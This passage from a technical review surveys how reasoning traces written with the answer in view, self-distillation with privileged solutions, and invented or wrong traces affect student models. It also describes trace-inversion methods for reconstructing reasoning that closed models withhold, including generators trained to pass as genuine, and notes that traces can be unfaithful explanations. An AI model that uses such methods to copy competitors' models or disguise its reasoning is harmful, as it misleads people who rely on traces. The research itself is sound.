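Peng and colleagues reported an even steeper fall. They trained Qwen3-8B on reverse-generated traces for 100,000 requests from LMArena, and its score on AIME 2025 dropped from 70.0% to 33.3%. On GPQA-Diamond, its score fell from 58.1% to 49.5%. The larger Qwen3-32B lost less, falling from 73.3% to 56.7% on AIME and from 64.1% to 60.6% on GPQA-Diamond.

They describe the AIME result as evidence that such traces "actively teach harmful reasoning patterns". But they also say the training data contained no mathematics comparable to competition problems, and a model can lose an ability that its new training data doesn't exercise. Their experiment can't separate these two explanations, because they report no AIME score for a student trained on answer-blind traces for the same requests. They did test answer-blind traces on ArenaHard's open-ended requests,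 where the difference was only about a point.

Fine-tuning also seems to damage Qwen3-8B's competition mathematics easily. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning on two other datasets lowered the model's AIME 2025 score from 46.7% to 13.3% with one and 6.7% with the other. Those drops are as large as the one Peng and colleagues attribute to rationalization.

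Trace length may have contributed. The reverse-generated traces that Peng and colleagues measured, from a smaller Qwen model, averaged about 380 tokens, while those in Lee and colleagues' experiment ran to many thousands of characters. Four passes through 100,000 short traces could teach a model to stop reasoning at length, which would hurt most on AIME. The style of the traces also appears to matter. When Peng and colleagues had the teacher outline each trace first, the student's AIME score was 44.2%, up from 33.3%, though the teacher still saw the answers and the requests still contained little mathematics. Most of the loss remains unexplained.

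### Showing the answer only after a failure

Lee and colleagues' main experiment leaves out the problems for which developers most need to show the teacher the answer. Qwen3-8B could solve all 935 problems in the set unaided, so an answer-blind trace was always available. When the teacher can't solve a problem, developers have to show it the answer or go without a trace.

Lee and colleagues followed STaR in showing the model the answer only for problems it had failed. They trained one student on the correct answer-blind traces alone and another on the same traces plus those rescued by showing the answer. For Qwen3-8B, the rescued traces made up 45.8% of the data and lowered the MATH-500 score from 95.2% to 91.2%. For DS-Qwen-7B, they made up 27.6% and lowered it from 92.2% to 90.7%. Both drops are smaller than expected from the share of rescued traces, perhaps because the rescued problems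 also taught the student something new.

Zelikman and colleagues found the opposite in 2022, when training on rescued traces raised GPT-J's accuracy on CommonsenseQA by almost four points. GPT-J could barely reason before training, whereas Qwen3-8B could already solve 95% of the test. GPT-J therefore had more room to improve from the extra problems and less reasoning ability for the rescued traces to damage.

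*Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (Goncharov, Vyazhev et al., 2026) compares both practices on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. DeepSeek V4 teachers wrote the traces for three student models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The students' accuracy fell when the teacher explained a given answer for every question, which is further reason to doubt that accuracy on multiple-choice tests is unaffected.

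Students averaged 52.49% when trained on traces in which the teacher first tried each question alone and saw the answer only to correct a mistake, compared with 51.61% when the teacher never saw the answer. With a shorter limit on the students' reasoning, the averages were 52.65% and 52.78%, respectively. Each figure comes from a single run per student, so the two methods are about equal. The corrected traces keep much of the teacher's original attempt, which may make them less harmful than explanations written entirely from the answer.

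Showing answers can also help. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, where each question comes with several passages and the model must combine facts from more than one. A student trained on its own correct traces gave exactly the right answer 42.6% of the time, compared with 51.0% for one trained with STaR-style rationalization. The student trained on rationalized traces also scored higher on two similar benchmarks, 2WikiMultiHopQA (61.3% against 52.1%) and HotpotQA (58.3% against 51.2%), but lower on QuALITY, a test of long-text comprehension (58.7% against 62.7%).

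As in STaR, rationalization gave the student more questions to learn from. The task may also suit rationalization better than mathematics does, because a teacher that knows the answer can look for the passages that support it, and the student will also have such passages when it answers a new question. On MuSiQue, training on rationalized traces worked better than training on the student's own traces, but a student trained on the answers alone scored higher than either, at 56.2%.

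## What happens when only the teacher sees the solution?

A developer can also train on reference solutions without having a teacher write anything. In on-policy self-distillation, the student attempts a problem, and a copy of the same model with the solution in its prompt scores every token of the attempt. ("On-policy" means that the training text comes from the current student.) The scores depend on the solution, so the student can learn from them to write as if it already knew the answer. The accuracy loss that Lee and colleagues measured with answer-shown traces may therefore be possible here too, even though this method produces no such traces.

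### Scoring one token

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, proposed the method for mathematics. Each training step works like this:

1. The student receives the problem x and writes an attempt ŷ of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher receives x, the reference solution y\*, an instruction to solve the problem "using your own approach", and the student's attempt. It generates no text. One pass over the attempt gives its probabilities for the next token at every position.
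3. The developer adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher keeps the weights the student started with.

The loss is the average gap between the two sets of probabilities,

L = (1/|ŷ|) Σₙ Σᵥ p_T(v | x, y\*, ŷ₍<n₎) · log [p_T(v | x, y\*, ŷ₍<n₎) / p_S(v | x, ŷ₍<n₎)],

where n runs over the positions in the attempt, v over all tokens in the vocabulary, and ŷ₍<n₎ is the text before position n. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when teacher and student agree.

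Suppose a student is looking for the remainder of 7^100 on division by 13 and has just written "100 is a multiple of 4, so the remainder is 9." The result is right but the reason is wrong, so this would be a good place to stop and check. With invented probabilities and only three possible next tokens, one update looks like this:

| Next token | Student | Teacher with the solution | Log ratio, teacher to student | Student after the update |
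|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 60% | 93% | +0.44 | 72% |
| Wait | 30% | 5% | −1.79 | 20% |
| Maybe | 10% | 2% | −1.61 | 8% |

The divergence at this position is 0.29. To reduce it, the update changes each token's raw score by the teacher's probability minus the student's. The step size here is 1, far larger than in practice. A teacher with the full solution could in principle detect the bad step, but the student's attempt already agrees with the answer in the teacher's prompt. The teacher therefore gives "Wait" a low probability, and the update makes the student less likely to check its work.

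### What the scores reward

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, showed what the log ratio in the table measures. For the token yₜ that the student wrote and the solution c, it is

uₜ = log [π(yₜ | x, c, y₍<t₎) / π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)],

where π is the model that plays both roles. This is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the solution, given the problem and the text so far. It is positive if seeing the solution makes the token more likely, negative if it makes the token less likely, and zero if the solution makes no difference.

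By Bayes' rule, uₜ is also the log of the factor by which knowing the token changes the solution's probability, provided the model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Summing uₜ over an attempt gives log [P(c | x, y) / P(c | x)]. An attempt therefore scores well if it makes that particular reference solution more likely. A valid attempt that uses a different method can score badly, and an invalid one that resembles the reference can score well.

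On contest problems, Shen, Cheng and colleagues found high scores for words such as "Given", "holds" and "succeeds", and low scores for "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively". *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern when an informed teacher scored an attempt that reached the right answer. At one point where the student wrote "but", the log ratio was −12.70, which means the teacher gave the word a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did.

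Shen, Cheng and colleagues then reversed the sign, so that training rewarded tokens that the solution makes less likely. They capped this reward and switched it off when the teacher's predictions became too certain. Across five models, the reversed method scored 2.1 to 11.5 points higher than GRPO, a standard form of RL that compares several attempts at each problem. Ordinary self-distillation did worse than GRPO on all five. This supports their account of the signal, although encouraging hesitation might help a model for reasons unrelated to the solution.

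The student also retains traces of individual training records. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for whether a particular problem and its reference answer were in the training data. Given one record from the data and one from outside it, the test ranked them correctly about 87.5% of the time. The student saw the problems during training, so this result doesn't show how much of the trace comes from the answers. These traces are still a privacy risk if the answers are, for example, confidential clinical notes.

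### Losses in models that reason at length

Kaur and colleagues applied self-distillation to five models trained to write long reasoning traces. The teacher saw a full solution to each training problem. They then tested the students on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, another high-school contest, with 16 attempts per problem:

| Model | Before | After | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | 17% |
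| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | 5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | 1% |

The paper's best evidence that the solution causes the loss comes from a separate test with a Qwen3-1.7B student and a larger Qwen3-8B teacher. When the teacher saw only the problem, the student's average rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the teacher also saw the solution, the student's average fell to 35.0%. Training attempts had the same length limit in both cases, so short attempts alone can't explain the loss.

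The loss in accuracy appears when the students have room for long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the three models that Kaur and colleagues tested at several limits did as well as before training or better. At 32,000 tokens and above, they matched their original scores or fell below them, and their answers were much shorter. The informed teacher also writes short solutions when asked to solve the problems, but it stays accurate because it has the answer. The student learns to write short solutions too, but has to solve the problems without the answer.

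Kaur and colleagues also counted forks, positions where several continuations are plausible and the reasoning could change direction. They counted a position as a fork if the teacher's most probable token had a probability below 0.25. For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, the median share of positions that were forks was about 8.3% when the teacher saw only the problem and 3.5% when it saw the full solution. For an instruction-tuned version of the model, which answers without a long trace, the share stayed near 6%. They measured this in the teacher's predictions, not in the trained student's behavior.

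The students expressed less doubt after training. Words that signal checking, such as "verify", fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, while those that signal backtracking or hedging fell by only 2% to 4%.

Lost hesitation probably does not explain most of the drop in accuracy. Shen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Purified OPSD*, counted hesitation words in answers to AIME problems. For Qwen3-8B, the count fell from about 73,000 to 40,000 during self-distillation. For a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek R1, it rose from 71,000 to 115,000, almost entirely because the model wrote "wait" more often, yet its accuracy also fell slightly. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found that informed teachers penalized these words both in training runs that helped the student and in runs that harmed it. Relaxing the penalty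 barely changed the student's use of the words. Kaur and colleagues say they have not shown a causal link.

The average score can also rise while the student's solutions become less varied. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the method, cites an experiment by Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeded fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The student had become more reliable on problems it could already solve but found fewer rare solutions.

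### Where the method helps

Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, reported that 100 steps of self-distillation raised the average on the same three contests from 37.1% to 42.5% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 61.2% to 61.4% for Qwen3-4B and from 61.8% to 63.4% for Qwen3-8B. The best GRPO results were 37.7%, 62.7% and 64.0%. Self-distillation beat GRPO at all three sizes only when they used its best checkpoint for each contest. But it needed one short attempt per problem, whereas GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens.

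Zhao and colleagues' experiments differ from the later ones mainly in the kind of attempt the student writes. Qwen3 can answer with or without a long reasoning trace. Zhao and colleagues turned thinking off while the student wrote its training attempts and on for the final tests. When Kaur and colleagues did the same with Qwen3-4B, its average score went from 59.1% to 59.0%. With thinking on during training, it fell to 53.2%.

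The loss function probably matters too. Zhao and colleagues cap how much any one vocabulary item can add to the loss, because stylistic words would otherwise outweigh mathematical ones. In the example above, "So" contributes 0.41. With a cap of 0.05, the value Zhang and colleagues use, its contribution becomes a constant and no longer affects the student's training. The remaining terms would make "Wait" slightly more likely. Kaur and colleagues used a different measure of the gap, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which also gave smaller gains in Zhao and colleagues' comparison.

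Some of the gain doesn't come from the solution. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with Zhao and colleagues' method but varied what the teacher saw. On held-out problems, accuracy rose by 1.8 points when the teacher had no reference and by 1.7 points when it had the answer to a different problem. It rose by 2.4 points with the correct answer or a full reasoning trace and by 3.1 points with a polished solution. The student, which writes its attempts with thinking mode off, seems to learn mostly from being scored by a teacher with thinking mode on. The extra benefit of the polished solution is too small to be certain. For SmolLM3-3B, a full trace added a clearer 2 points at step 50. When the students wrote long attempts in training, accuracy fell instead of rising in both model families.

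Kaur and colleagues conclude that self-distillation helps instruction-tuned models more reliably than thinking models. When they trained on arithmetic puzzles instead of contest-style problems, the average scores of their two instruction-tuned models each rose by 0.6 points, while one thinking model lost 1.1 points and the other gained 1.6. These differences are too small to support much of a distinction between the two kinds of model. Shen, Cheng and colleagues found that one instruction-tuned model improved by less than a point and another got worse.

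The results for agents are more encouraging. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, trained models to handle customer service requests and plan trips. The teacher saw a stronger model's tool calls on the same task, or a hint summarizing them, but not that model's reasoning. Training rewarded the student for completing the task and penalized it for departing from the teacher's probabilities. With Qwen3-8B, this beat the usual method of fine-tuning followed by RL, even when that method included the stronger model's reasoning. The reward may matter because a shortcut that works only with the hint will usually fail when the student tries it without the hint.

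### How much should the teacher see?

Robert and Qader propose that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it when working alone. They take the idea from robotics. In one project, a teacher learned to drive with an exact map of every car and pedestrian, and a student with only a camera learned to imitate the teacher. This worked because the camera image contains most of what is on the map. A math problem also determines its answer, but the student has to work it out.

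They use this rule to rank what a teacher might be shown by risk, though they describe the ranking as only partly supported. The bare final answer is the riskiest, followed by a worked solution, a full reasoning trace, a plan, a list of grading criteria, and feedback on errors. They cite Yu and colleagues, who compared five conditions on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. Students scored 59.5 when the teacher saw the final answer, 63.0 when it saw nothing extra, and 71.3 when it saw hints for each step without the calculations. But the teacher in that experiment was a stronger model than the student, so the result may not apply to self-distillation.

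Within self-distillation, the evidence doesn't support putting the bare answer at the top. Kaur and colleagues found that it did less damage than a full solution when students could write long answers. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, compared five kinds of help with thinking off during training. The table shows averages over the three contests, using the best of eight checkpoints for each contest:

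| What the teacher saw | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Name of a method | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| A way to frame the problem | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Type of problem | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |
| Untrained model | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |

For the two larger models, giving the teacher only the answer worked as well as giving it the full solution, and a hint of about 20 to 40 tokens worked slightly better than either. A possible explanation, based on pointwise mutual information, is that a full solution changes the probability of many words throughout the attempt, while a bare answer gives the teacher much less to match. The teacher also can't put the answer into the text, which it can do when it writes the trace itself.

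Showing the teacher a corrected copy of the student's own attempt may work better still. Robert and Qader cite a study by Kara and Ersoy in which only the faulty steps of the attempt were rewritten. Students taught this way scored 5.27 points higher than students whose teacher saw the reference solution. A reference solution shifts the teacher's probabilities even where the student is right, because the student may have phrased a correct step differently.

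### Keeping part of the difference

*Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) keeps the full solution but weakens its influence. The teacher scores each attempt twice, once with only the first part of the reference trace and once with all of it. The partial view gives probabilities q_part, and the complete view gives q_full. The student then learns from a target between the two. Robert and Qader write this target as

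q_λ = q_part + λ(q_full − q_part), with λ = 0.6.

At λ = 0 the student learns only from the partly informed teacher, and at λ = 1 only from the fully informed one. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* describes the difference as a "log shift", so the method probably mixes log-probabilities, which gives q_λ ∝ q_part^(1−λ) · q_full^λ. This remains a valid distribution when λ is above 1, which the paper allows, whereas mixing the probabilities directly can make some of them negative.

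In the 7^100 example, suppose the first half of the solution introduces Fermat's little theorem but stops before the answer. The partly informed teacher might give "Wait" a probability of 20%, "So" 74% and "Maybe" 6%, while the fully informed teacher gives "Wait" 5%. The plain formula then sets the target for "Wait" at 11%, and the logarithmic formula sets it at about 9%. The student still learns to hesitate less, but the effect is weaker.

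Robert and Qader report that the method reduces the number of shortcuts that depend on the solution by more than 20%. However, λ shrinks everything the second half of the solution contributes, including corrections the student could use. The first half is also privileged information and may contain the main idea.

### Subtracting what the solution predicts by itself

Shen, Tong and colleagues try to separate the useful part of the signal from the leak. They run the frozen original model over the student's attempt three times, with the problem and the solution in its prompt (π_T), with the solution alone (π_ref), and with the problem alone (P₀). The student's target is

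P(v) ∝ P₀(v) · [π_T(v) / π_ref(v)]^(1/β),

with β = 1 in the main experiments. If a token is likely just because it fits the solution, the model favors it even without the problem. The ratio is then close to 1, and the target stays near what the model would have written unaided.

Suppose the model with only the solution gives "So" 92%, "Wait" 6% and "Maybe" 2%. These nearly match the informed teacher's probabilities, so the preference for "So" comes from the solution. Multiplying the student's original probabilities by the ratios and rescaling gives targets of 63% for "So", 26% for "Wait" and 10% for "Maybe". In ordinary self-distillation, the target for "Wait" would be 5%. Shen, Tong and colleagues also limit extreme ratios. The extra passes add less than 10% to the training time.

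They justify the subtraction by splitting the teacher's signal into log π_ref − log π_student and log π_T − log π_ref. The first, solution-only part was larger than the whole signal, and the second partly canceled it. This is weaker evidence of memorization than they suggest. A model that can't see the problem will differ greatly from one that can, so the solution-only part would be large even if nothing leaked. A detailed solution may also reveal most of the problem, in which case the subtraction also removes useful guidance.

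The corrected method nevertheless raised the contest average by 1.5 to 4.2 points over the untrained model in tests with four models and two training sets, while ordinary self-distillation lowered it in seven of the eight cases. After training with the corrected method, Qwen3-8B still used words of doubt at about its original rate. The contest scores come from the best checkpoint in each run, which favors trained models over untrained ones.

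*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) compared the methods at a fixed point, step 100. The corrected target left Qwen3 models 0.74 to 1.86 points above their original accuracy, and the ordinary one left them 1.92 to 3.57 points below it. In this test, teacher and student started from the same weights and both had thinking on, so a teacher without the solution would have had nothing to teach, and the gain must come from the solution. When both targets were used with the same loss function on an OLMo model, accuracy rose from 55.76% to 58.52% with the corrected target and fell to 52.35% with the ordinary one.

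## Can invented or wrong reasoning still teach well?

Researchers have raised student models' accuracy by training them on traces that end in wrong answers, contain irrelevant facts or belong to a different problem. Such traces look much worse than a retrieved solution, so it may seem unlikely that a correct trace does harm just because its writer already had the answer.

### Failed attempts as training data

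In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemma-2-27B write 64 solutions to each problem in several training sets. They sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was right, then trained smaller models on one group or the other. For comparison, they also trained models on solutions written by people. The table shows the best accuracy for some of these models. There are no human solutions for Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

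| Student and test | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH-500 | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MBPP | 28% | 45% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Countdown | – | 16% | 36% |

The human solutions were a weak baseline, since Gemma-2-2B scored the same 17% on MATH-500 without training when its prompt included four worked examples. Training on traces with wrong answers worked about as well as training on traces with right answers on GSM8K, but far worse on Countdown, where one wrong operation makes the final result wrong.

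Chandra and colleagues suggest that the wrong-answer traces work because they contain many correct steps and resemble what the student would write. They read ten wrong-answer and ten right-answer traces from Gemma. Six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor problems, while four of the right-answer traces were fundamentally flawed.

They also had Gemma write traces full of made-up formulas and false lemmas. After training on these alone, Gemma-2-2B scored 8% on MATH-500, below the 12% it had scored before training, with no examples in the prompt. At the start of training, the model's loss, which is lower for text it already gives a high probability, was 0.59 on the flawed traces, 0.57 on the right-answer traces and 0.86 on the human solutions. Since the first two losses are nearly equal, the gap between 8% and the 23% scored after training on right-answer traces must come mostly from the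 content of the steps.

The wrong-answer traces are also failed derivations, not retrieved solutions. The teacher tried to solve each problem, so its steps didn't depend on an answer that the student won't have. Students learn from these traces, which is a good reason to doubt the correctness filter but doesn't show that the origin of a trace is unimportant.

A second experiment makes a stronger case for style. Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, studied 17,000 successful traces from a reasoning model and listed the phrases that mark a change of direction, such as "Wait" and "What if". They then asked GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, to solve problems in this style, and kept the traces with right answers. For a further dataset, GPT-4o-mini altered those traces so that they ended in wrong answers. These are the students' scores on MATH-500:

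| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 52.8% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek R1's traces | 68.4% | 78.2% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o's imitations | 64.2% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
| Imitations with wrong endings | 48.2% | 62.8% | 80.2% |
| Answers without traces | 40.6% | 56.2% | 78.8% |

Training on the imitation traces worked almost as well as training on real ones, at least for the two smaller students. But the wrong endings removed roughly half or more of every student's gain, even though, as Lippmann and Yang point out, the reasoning before the ending was correct. The style instructions also raised GPT-4o's score from 75.4% to 81.2%, so they improved the content of its reasoning as well as the wording.

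### Traces from the wrong maze

The best evidence that content can be irrelevant comes from mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The traces came from A\*, a search algorithm that always explores next the cell n with the lowest

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the distance from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the distance to the goal. Each trace logs every cell that the algorithm adds to its list or finishes with, so a program can check it line by line.

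Valmeekam and colleagues built one training set by shuffling the search traces among 500,000 mazes, so each maze kept its correct path but received another maze's trace. A model trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same type, compared with 79.9% for a model trained with the correct traces and 83.3% for one trained with the shuffled traces. On a more open, cave-like type of maze, shuffling raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%. The models trained on shuffled traces produced no valid traces.

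The steps in these traces can't be what helped, because they describe another maze. *Position* (2025), an essay from the same research group, proposes that students benefit from a consistent pattern in the training data. The extra tokens may also give the model more computation before it commits to a path. Consistency does seem to matter. In a smaller experiment, shuffling a small share of the traces lowered accuracy, which recovered only as that share grew. Most real datasets that contain retrieved solutions are mixtures too, though nobody has shown that their mix affects accuracy in the same way.

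Unlike a retrieved solution, a shuffled trace contains no information about the correct path, so a student can't learn from it to announce a path first and justify it afterwards. A trace written with the answer in view can state the right answer at a point where the student would have to guess. Irrelevant text may therefore do less damage than relevant text that depends on information the student doesn't have.

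Results with ordinary language models are less dramatic. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, used questions that come with a passage or a list of facts. Their traces name the type of question and then the fact that answers it. In the corrupted version, both are wrong but the final answer is right. Across seven combinations of student model and dataset, the corrupted traces gave higher accuracy in three and the correct traces in four. In one of the three where corrupted traces did better, the difference was three questions out of 376.

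In five of the seven cases, students trained on the answers alone did better than those trained on correct traces. These questions mostly require finding a fact, so the traces were of little use and errors in them could do little harm.

### Why developers invent the reasoning

Developers now have a practical reason to hope that invented reasoning works. The companies with the strongest models usually return only an answer and perhaps a short summary of the reasoning, so other developers can collect the answers but have to find the reasoning elsewhere. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) write in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* that companies withhold full traces because they help competitors copy a model and may reveal private information or safety policies.

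Zhang and colleagues' method, trace inversion, starts with an open model whose reasoning traces are visible. They train a second model to reconstruct each trace from the question and the answer, with or without a summary. They then give this inversion model a closed model's answers and train a student model on the traces that the inversion model writes. The inversion model is shown the answer before it writes each trace.

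With answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 71.2% to 76.0% on MATH-500 and from 28.3% to 43.7% on JEEBench, a set of science and mathematics questions. Training on the answers alone gave 68.4% and 27.6%. But traces from DeepSeek R1, the open model in this experiment, gave 72.2% and 43.7%, so most of the benefit didn't require a closed model. For a Llama student, R1's traces worked better than the invented ones on both tests.

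The method did poorly on programming. A Llama student trained on invented traces scored 20.7% on HumanEval+. When Zhang and colleagues left the traces out of the programming examples and kept only the answers, the score rose to 51.2%.

*RECAST* uses prompts instead of a trained inversion model. One model receives the question and the closed model's answer, and writes a first-person solution in five stages, from understanding the problem to checking the result. It is prompted to include approaches that "I" considered and abandoned, and not to reveal the answer before the end. If the text is too short, the model must add omitted steps and alternatives. A second model removes any remaining signs of how the trace was produced. The paper reports a complete run on a single problem and makes no claim about student models' accuracy.

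### A generator trained to imitate real traces

The most favorable result for invented reasoning comes from *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026), which trains two models against each other. The generator, a Qwen model, was shown the answers and learned to restore the reasoning that Wang had removed from 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max. The critic learned to tell real traces from generated ones.

Wang then ran five rounds in which the generator wrote 5,000 traces at a time. Traces that fooled the critic became training data for the critic, and the others served as negative examples for the generator. The critic had to be at least as large as the generator, because a smaller one learned superficial cues and gave the generator no useful feedback.

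To measure progress, Wang had GPT-6.1 Sol rate from 0 to 1 how likely each trace was to be genuine. Real traces averaged 0.66. Scores for generated traces rose from 0.54 to 0.68, and to 0.82 when the critic picked the best of four. The 0.82 is well above the score for real traces, which suggests the judge was rewarding typical features of the style. Neither the judge nor the critic checks whether the steps are correct.

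For the main test, Wang trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on five datasets. Each used the same 5,000 prompts from coding sessions with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but the reasoning and answers came from different sources:

| Source of the reasoning | Source of the answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | 64.63% | 52.38% |
| Wang's generator | Fable 5 | 68.29% | 59.52% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 46.95% | 24.60% |
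| Trace inversion | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.66% | 6.61% |
| Wang's generator | GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.15% | 60.05% |

Students trained on the generated reasoning scored higher on both tests than students trained on Fable 5's own reasoning with the same Fable 5 answers. Wang suspects that a student learns more easily from reasoning in the style of its own model family. On three general-knowledge tests, which the students answered without reasoning, scores were similar across all five datasets.

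Each figure comes from one training run, and the paper promotes a service that supplies traces made with this method. The lead on HumanEval+ is six problems out of 164, and it depends on when training stops. At step 600, the student trained on Fable 5's reasoning led 66.46% to 56.10%. Its score then fell to 33.54% at step 1,200 and recovered by the end. The lead on MBPP+ is more convincing because it held at all five checkpoints, though it ranged from 2 to almost 15 points.

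It is also unclear whether the experiment compared the generated traces with full reasoning or with summaries. Wang calls the Fable 5 reasoning real, but also writes that the strongest models return only an answer or a short summary. The Fable 5 reasoning came from a public collection of coding sessions. If that collection contains summaries, the experiment shows that generated reasoning outperforms summaries, which is much easier than outperforming full reasoning.

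The last row of the table is the fair comparison for trace inversion, because both datasets use GPT-6.1 Sol's answers. The gap there is still more than 50 points. Wang says that the inverted traces often restated the answer instead of deriving it, and that the student repeated itself endlessly. At its best checkpoint, the student had scored 21.95% and 42.59%. Zhang and colleagues had also found weak results on code, but no comparable collapse, so part of the collapse may come from how Wang applied their method.

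The Qwen3.8-Max row counts against the idea that a familiar style explains the results. Those traces are real examples of the style the generator imitates, yet the student trained on them did badly and began to repeat itself. Wang guesses that this happened partly because Qwen3.8-Max is a distilled model, and says that students of such models tend to get stuck in loops. The comparison changes both the reasoning and the answers, so it can't settle how much style matters, but a familiar style clearly isn't enough to make a student perform well.

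### Why the results disagree

On the same two coding tests, Lee and colleagues found that students scored 9 to 10 points lower when the teacher was given the solution. Wang's generator is also given the solution, yet its traces worked better than the teacher's. Both results can be right because the experiments made different comparisons.

Lee and colleagues changed only whether the teacher saw the answer, while Wang changed the writer, the style and the access to the answer together. The generated traces could therefore come out ahead even if showing the answer hurt them somewhat, because familiar wording could have helped more. Testing the effect of showing the answer would require traces in the same Qwen style, with equally good solutions, written without access to those solutions. Wang's five datasets include none.

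Other work supports the idea that wording matters this much. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) explains why a foreign style is hard to learn from. The student departs slightly from the teacher at each step, and over a long trace it reaches situations its training didn't cover. When Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase human solutions without adding detail, Gemma-2-9B's score on MATH-500 rose from 30% to 37%, higher than with any of Gemma's own traces.

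Rewording can also ruin a dataset. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrote a teacher's traces using an instruction optimized to make them useless to a student. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 74.9% on GSM8K after training on the original traces and 13.6% after training on the rewritten ones.

Another difference is how the writer learned to use the answer. A model that simply receives an instruction to justify an answer tends to state it early, which did most of the damage in Lee and colleagues' experiment. They found that the loss nearly disappeared when the answer stayed in the prompt but the instruction to argue toward it was gone. Wang's generator and Zhang and colleagues' inversion model learned from real traces, whose writers had to find the answer first. Suppose such a generator has learned the open model's distribution P(R | Q, A) perfectly.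 If the answers also come from the open model, the invented traces follow

Σ_A P(A | Q) · P(R | Q, A) = P(R | Q),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. This is the distribution of the model's ordinary answer-blind traces, so nothing in the invented ones would reveal that their writer had seen the answer.

Zhang and colleagues ran a test close to this ideal case, in which R1 supplied both the traces used to train the inversion model and the answers it had to explain. Without summaries, the invented traces gave Qwen2.5-7B 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 72.2% for R1's real traces on the same questions. But on JEEBench, the invented traces gave only 33.2%, compared with 43.7% for the real ones. A real inversion model is imperfect, and it probably gets worse when it has to explain a stronger model's answers, because it has seen few real traces that reach them. Wang didn't report how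 early the generated traces state their answers, which would have been a useful check.

Some students also had more reasoning ability to lose than others. Lee and colleagues' main student was already strong at mathematics, whereas Wang used a base model with no later training in reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues used models that don't normally write long traces. For students like Wang's and Zhang's, even a flawed example of extended reasoning can be an improvement.

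It may also help if the student writes most of the trace. Li and colleagues start with the student's attempts at questions about several passages. A second model corrects each attempt against the passages and is given the answer only if the attempt was wrong. After training on the corrected attempts, the student scored 58.4% on MuSiQue and 68.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, about 7 points above STaR-style rationalization on each. The method also beat training on answers alone, but by only about 2 points on MuSiQue. Because it also selects traces and gives the final answer extra weight in training, the student's own wording explains only part of the gain.

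### Teaching well and reporting truthfully

All these experiments measure a trace's value by the student's later accuracy. Zhang and colleagues are right that an invented trace doesn't need to match the closed model's real reasoning for that purpose, but the difference is important to anyone who reads the trace to find out how a model reached its answer.

A model can give a correct answer after a reasoning trace that does nothing to support it. One question in Bhambri and colleagues' study asks where Morus Hasratyan also worked while employed at a university in 1965 and 1966. A student model trained on corrupted traces wrote that it needed the fact that Hasratyan worked at a Royal Air Force college in 1959. It then gave the correct answer, the History Museum of Armenia. The trace is worthless as an explanation, but the student would get full marks on a test that graded only final answers.

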